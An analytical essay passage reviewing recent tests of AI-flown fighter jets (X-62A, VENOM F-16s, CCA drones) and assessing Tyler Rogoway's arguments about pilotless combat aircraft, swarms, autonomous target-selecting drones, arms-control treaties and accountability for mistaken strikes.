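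The April 2026 tests addressed a more basic weakness, the earlier agents' reliance on perfect information about their opponents. An agent now had to find its target with an infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft's heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 successful intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. In each intercept, the agent flew the X-62A into a tactical position against the target.

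This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can work with the imperfect data of a real sensor, but it does not show that an agent can win a dogfight that way. Lockheed Martin did not say whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many attempts failed. The Air Force plans to add a radar next. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) identified it as RTX's PhantomStrike.

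AI agents have also begun flying F-16s that are closer to the standard model. Under Project VENOM, the Air Force set out to convert six F-16s into test aircraft. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that check flights began in June 2026 and that an agent flew one of the jets a month later, with a pilot monitoring from the cockpit. DARPA (2026) said that contractors had developed the conversion kit under ACE. The kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The VENOM jets will let the Air Force test several AI-flown aircraft together, which it can't do with the X-62A because there is only one.

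DARPA will use them in a new program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on combat among several aircraft beyond visual range. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who led the 2022 study of pilots' trust, now manages the program. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* gives 12 to 24 months as the timeline for moving from single aircraft to groups.

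DARPA expects AIR to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, the Air Force's effort to build drones that fight alongside crewed fighters. Lockheed Martin has tested a similar arrangement with Iowa's L-29s. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that a human controller in another aircraft directed the jets.

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported in September 2026 that AI systems now "routinely" fly mock dogfights within visual range. Combat beyond visual range is harder to automate in one important respect, because an agent may have to act on sensor data that is incomplete or wrong. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in such conditions and how far people could trust it.

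## What does Rogoway argue about AI-flown combat aircraft?

Tyler Rogoway argues that the US should have built pilotless combat jets in large numbers years ago, and that they would be most powerful fighting as a group, without waiting for a person to approve each attack. He made this case in 2016, four years before the AlphaDogfight final. In 2024, he warned that much cheaper drones able to choose their own targets would spread first, and that treaties probably couldn't stop them. Neither piece discusses the trials or ACE, so neither gives his verdict on them. The dogfighting results support one part of his case, that software can maneuver and aim very well, but they are little evidence that it can identify targets, coordinate a large group or save money.

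### What Rogoway wanted the Air Force to build

Rogoway's 2016 essay for TWZ is about the unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV), a pilotless aircraft built to do the work of a fighter or strike jet. He had in mind a stealthy flying wing about the size of a crewed fighter. Its basic job would be to fly deep into defended airspace, bomb targets at known locations and return. A group of UCAVs should also be able to share sensor data and respond together to unexpected threats.

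Rogoway distinguishes three levels of control. Under man-in-the-loop control, a person flies the aircraft through a screen and makes all tactical choices, as with the Predator and Reaper drones. A semi-autonomous aircraft flies itself, but a person must approve or direct its key decisions. His example is the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. An autonomous aircraft receives no human direction during the mission and could find and destroy a target by itself.

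Rogoway's main evidence is a pair of experimental jets, the X-45As, which Boeing developed in a program with DARPA. The first flew in May 2002, and by early 2005 the two were flying mock combat missions together. On the program's 50th test flight, a simulated enemy radar switched on without warning. The software classified the threat, then compared the jets' positions, weapons and fuel to work out a plan. One jet turned to attack and sent a request for permission, which the operator on the ground approved. The pair then dealt with another simulated threat that was harder to detect.

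Rogoway concluded that pilotless aircraft could handle surprises, in some ways better than crewed ones, and that dozens or even hundreds could cooperate in the same way. The test is reasonable evidence that two aircraft could divide up a simple job, but weak evidence about hundreds, which would have to keep sharing data while the enemy jammed their links and shot some of them down. The test was also semi-autonomous by Rogoway's own definition, because a person approved the attack.

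The software Rogoway imagined differed from the agents that later flew in DARPA's dogfights. He expected a swarm to rely on pre-loaded responses to particular situations, with some AI to handle complex ones. That is closer to the "if-then" autonomy that engineers can inspect than to an agent that learned from billions of its own commands. Heron's success therefore doesn't show that Rogoway's swarm would have worked, though learned agents might now do some of the jobs he intended for pre-loaded responses.

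### Would UCAVs save money?

Rogoway wrote that the Air Force might get four or even six UCAVs for the price of one advanced stealth fighter. He said others had suggested this ratio but gave no source. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that the Air Force thought it might pay only $1,200 per pound for its CCA drones, roughly a third of what crewed fighters cost per pound. At that price, the Air Force could buy four drones for the price of one fighter if each weighed about three-quarters as much as the fighter, or six if each weighed about half as much.

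His ratios are therefore plausible for a small drone but optimistic for the fighter-sized aircraft he described. The $1,200 figure is also a hope that depends on keeping the radar and other equipment cheap. Rogoway answered that a group can share expensive equipment. In his example of six UCAVs, three mostly carry weapons, two carry sensors, and one refuels the others and jams enemy radar. This would save money, but losing the two sensor aircraft could leave the other four nearly blind. Rogoway suggested fully equipping every aircraft when a mission needed more redundancy, which would give up much of the saving.

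Rogoway expected the biggest saving to come from training. A fighter flies mostly to keep its pilots in practice, and he put the cost of flying an F-35 at $32,000 an hour or more. At 200 hours a year, that is at least $6.4 million per jet. A UCAV could stay in a hangar until a war, apart from test flights and occasional exercises. Designers could then build it to last a couple of thousand flight hours instead of the 8,000 expected of a crewed fighter.

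The AlphaDogfight Trials give this argument some support, because Heron's agent learned to fight entirely in simulation. But the agents that flew the X-62A behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, and engineers changed them almost daily. An air force would have to fly at least some of its UCAVs regularly to check new software, and human crews would need practice fighting alongside them. Neither the trials nor ACE was designed to measure the cost of running such a force.

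Rogoway's arguments about range and losses depend less on AI. He gave the F-35A's combat radius as about 590 miles, and wrote that UCAV designs generally had two to four times the radius of crewed fighters. Flying wings are efficient, and an aircraft without a cockpit has more room for fuel. The extra range would matter against China, whose missiles threaten nearby air bases and whose fighters could attack the tankers that refuel American jets. Commanders could also send UCAVs on more dangerous missions, because there would be no crew to lose or rescue.

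Rogoway's related argument about numbers has good support. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a fighter supply chain sized to produce about 150 planes a year. New orders take two to three years to arrive, and a much larger wartime order would take far longer. A simpler aircraft that factories could build quickly would help even if it weren't as cheap as Rogoway hoped.

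### How a UCAV could win without out-turning a fighter

Rogoway wrote that existing UCAVs "could never turn successfully with a modern fighter jet" in a classic dogfight, but he argued that they might not have to.

If one aircraft in the group briefly detected an enemy, several others could point their sensors at the same piece of sky from different angles. They might be able to track even a stealthy jet well enough to guide a missile by combining their data. The UCAV in the best position would then fire with its own radar switched off, and the enemy might not notice until the missile's seeker locked on. At close range, the latest version of the AIM-9X Sidewinder missile could turn more than 180 degrees after launch, so the UCAV might be able to hit a fighter without turning to face it.

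Rogoway also suggested a UCAV designed specifically for air combat. Without a pilot on board, it could pull more g than a human can tolerate. He thought firing missiles at it or trying to outmaneuver it would therefore be nearly useless.

DARPA's dogfights tested little of this. Heron's agent won by keeping its nose on the opponent, which Rogoway thought missiles might make unnecessary. Commander Price expected that an AI could take missile shots faster than a pilot, which is closer to Rogoway's argument, but the trials had no missiles. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a swarm would have to work out from its sensors. Both sides flew the same type of aircraft, whereas a flying wing and a fighter would be very unevenly matched. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) considers the use of a single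 aircraft type an underemphasized limitation because differences between aircraft matter so much in a dogfight.

A higher g limit would let such an aircraft turn faster, but both sides in the trials had the F-16's limits, so the results don't show how much this would help. Elsewhere in the essay, Rogoway attributed the UCAV's long range partly to its not having to maneuver hard. An aircraft strong enough for extreme turns would probably be heavier and more expensive, and could lose some of that range.

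Uncrewed fighters of a kind now exist. Newdick (2026) reported in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* that Turkey's security forces had accepted their first three Kizilelma jets after about 600 test and training sorties. The manufacturer, Baykar, calls the Kizilelma the world's first operational uncrewed fighter. Newdick distinguishes it from the typical UCAV, which is built mainly for ground attack, because Baykar also designed it for air-to-air combat. Rogoway was right that such aircraft were feasible, but three deliveries don't show how they would do against a good pilot in a modern fighter.

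### Why did the Air Force seem uninterested?

The Air Force left a joint UCAV program with the Navy in 2006 and canceled another drone project, the MQ-X, in 2012. The Navy continued, and its experimental X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in the air in 2015. Rogoway offered two explanations for the Air Force's decisions.

One possibility Rogoway raises is that the Air Force already had a small, secret fleet of unmanned combat air vehicles (UCAVs). A stealthy reconnaissance drone, the RQ-170, turned up in Afghanistan in 2007, and Rogoway reasoned that its maker, Lockheed Martin, could have built and tested an armed version. The Air Force also retired the F-117 stealth attack jet in 2008 without an obvious replacement. UCAVs would be relatively easy to hide because they need few training flights.

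The other explanation is that Air Force leaders were protecting pilots' jobs and status, and the enormous F-35 program, from a competitor. Rogoway thought both explanations might be true, and that both were bad for the country. A secret fleet would be too small to make much difference, and hiding it would lead Congress to make poor decisions about what to buy.

Rogoway presented both explanations as inferences, with no document or witness to confirm either. The Air Force said it canceled the MQ-X because it could upgrade its Reapers and wanted to see how the Navy's work turned out. Rogoway called the idea of the Air Force following the Navy almost laughable, but following another service isn't an unusual way to save money. His argument is also hard to test, because an absence of visible UCAVs fits either of his explanations.

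A little evidence of institutional rivalry appeared later. In 2025, an anonymous former defense official told Fox News that the Air Force wanted to rush its next crewed fighter, the F-47, into service "to beat unmanned advocates to the trough." This is one person's view, and it concerns a decision made long after 2006.

Rogoway's warning that rivals would build these aircraft has held up better. A later TWZ article describes a US-China gap in UCAVs that is still widening. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* describes a pilotless design about the size of China's J-10 fighter, though the aircraft on display may have been a mock-up. American companies are also still pursuing the idea. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics Developing Strike-Recon Flying Wing Called NextGen That Uses Hybrid-Electric Propulsion*, reported on a new drone that sounds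 close to what Rogoway wanted, though a company developing it doesn't mean the Air Force has ordered it.

### Swarm or wingman?

The Air Force has instead chosen drones that support crewed fighters. Rogoway discussed this idea in 2016 and called it "tethering." A fighter's crew would tell a drone where to fly, what to attack or what to jam. He thought this would give the crew more weapons and keep them out of some dangerous situations. A short, directional radio link from the cockpit would also be harder to jam than a satellite link to a distant ground station.

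But he insisted that tethering was no substitute for an autonomous swarm. A drone tethered to a crewed fighter has to wait for the crew's decisions. If the crew took ten seconds to consider each attack request, 24 requests would take four minutes. A swarm could assign all 24 targets almost at once. Rogoway considered the two approaches complementary, because the same UCAVs could attack as a swarm in the first days of a war and join crewed fighters later.

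The Air Force's plans changed several times before it settled on combining crewed fighters with CCAs. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Brown et al., 2025) describes a program that began in the 2010s as a plan for a new crewed fighter and had become a "family of systems" including CCAs by 2022. The Air Force paused the crewed fighter in July 2024, then announced the F-47 in March 2025. Moscioni reports that the Air Force wanted at least 1,000 CCAs to accompany 300 of the new fighters and 200 F-35s, or about two for each crewed jet.

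Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes an F-22 pilot giving a CCA high-level directives as an airborne "quarterback", which is looser control than the kind Rogoway criticized. A drone that can handle more of the details itself spends less time waiting for the pilot. Rogoway still follows these aircraft closely. His *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (2026) covers the first flight of another candidate for the program.

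Moscioni, a Navy pilot writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that drones are best used as wingmen. He points out that people have predicted the end of the fighter pilot before. In 2015, the Navy secretary said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought. Moscioni also cites a general at Edwards Air Force Base who said AI can do "unexpected things" in flight, and notes that China's newest large combat jets appear to have cockpits.

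These are good reasons not to remove pilots yet, but much weaker support for Moscioni's recommendation to keep encouraging crewed aircraft through the end of the century. The failed predictions show that the military kept buying crewed fighters, which we would also expect if Rogoway were right about pilot culture. China is developing large pilotless jets as well as crewed ones, so its crewed jets don't show that it has rejected pilotless ones.

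Communications may be the more serious problem for a swarm. Mike Garcia, a former congressman and Navy fighter pilot, told Fox News that an all-drone force would need fast, high-capacity networks that don't exist yet. Rogoway had anticipated this problem and proposed passing data from one UCAV to the next over narrow links that are hard to intercept. If the links failed, the aircraft could split into smaller groups or continue alone. But a UCAV on its own would lose the shared sensor data that his air-to-air argument depends on.

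Wingmen also need good links, though usually over shorter distances. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that the mission leader should control CCAs when plans have to change quickly, and that pilots will need high-capacity communications and well-designed software to do so. For now, the evidence for the wingman is stronger, because an F-22 pilot has directed one in flight. The X-45A tests involved two aircraft, and AI flew only one in ACE's live dogfights, far fewer than the dozens in a swarm.

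### Cheap drones that choose their own targets

By 2024, Rogoway was more worried about a simpler technology, inexpensive drones that choose their own targets. In TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, he argued that they would soon be used in large numbers. Most small attack drones in Ukraine needed a continuous radio link to a pilot, which limited their range and left them open to jamming. Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 didn't need a link but could only hit fixed locations. A drone that recognized targets itself could hunt for moving vehicles hundreds of miles away.

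Rogoway expected drones that recognize targets on their own to spread sooner than swarms because each drone can work alone. A swarm needs a wide-area network, which adds cost, complexity and new weaknesses. Target recognition is also an old idea that some cruise missiles have used for decades, comparing camera images with stored ones. The necessary sensors and software have become cheap because businesses use them too.

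The forecast looks reasonable so far. Rogoway noted that both sides in Ukraine were already racing to field such drones and had used the technology to a limited degree. In June 2026, Small Wars Journal ran an article headlined "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers." One such case would be an important step, but not the mass use he predicted.

He doubted that a treaty could stop this. Most of the parts have civilian uses, so governments can't restrict them as they would a missile, and he couldn't see how anyone would enforce a ban. A country that kept a person in control of every drone would usually pay more for each one and could face an enemy with many more, so even governments that signed a ban would be tempted to break it. Once cheap autonomous drones were common, it would also be harder to argue against advanced ones that were better at telling targets apart.

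Rogoway argues convincingly that a ban would be widely violated, but less convincingly that it would achieve almost nothing. His point about enforcement is especially strong. Two drones can look identical when only one has software that lets it choose a target, so inspectors could not rely on counting aircraft as they can with bombers. But a treaty could be useful without stopping every violation. It might discourage large manufacturers from selling such drones, or make governments less willing to admit using them. Rogoway himself accepted that export controls could help with some components.

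### Mistaken strikes and accountability

In the 2016 essay, Rogoway wrote that in a war with a major power, an accidental strike on the wrong target would be "the last thing we will be worrying about." He admitted that this might sound callous, but thought the stakes would be too high to give up a winning weapon. In 2024, he called the moral implications disturbing and acknowledged that "horrific errors" could occur even at strict settings. He added, without giving figures, that human operators might be even less reliable.

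The 2016 view is plausible as a prediction about governments, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss the problem, because a drone that misidentifies its target may also hit its own side. Moscioni says that before pilots can trust a CCA, they need confidence, among other things, that it will attack the correct aircraft. The AlphaDogfight Trials could not test whether an AI would do so, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy.

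Rogoway compared UCAVs to cruise missiles, which also strike without a person guiding them all the way. The comparison works well for a fixed target, which someone chose before launch, but less well for a UCAV searching for vehicles, even inside a zone where planners have authorized it to fire. Rogoway thought matching images and three-dimensional models would prevent indiscriminate attacks, but even a low error rate can be a serious problem when most vehicles are civilian.

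Rogoway recognized in 2024 that making targeting software less likely to attack the wrong targets also makes it miss more of the right ones, and he expected countries fighting for higher stakes to accept more errors. Suppose an area contains 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. Software that recognizes 90% of the military trucks and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military trucks would attack 18 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so more than a third of its targets would be wrong. A stricter setting might reduce the number of civilian trucks attacked to one, but the software would then find only 12 of the military trucks.

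Those settings also affect who is responsible for a strike. When a person approves each strike, investigators can ask what that person saw and knew. With an autonomous drone, they would have to look at the commander who chose the area, whoever set the required level of certainty, and the software's developers. Records of the settings would help, because a commander could then have to answer for sending drones into a crowded area with a low certainty threshold. They would help much less if the software failed in a way nobody had foreseen. The same difficulty has kept learned agents from being certified for ordinary combat jets.
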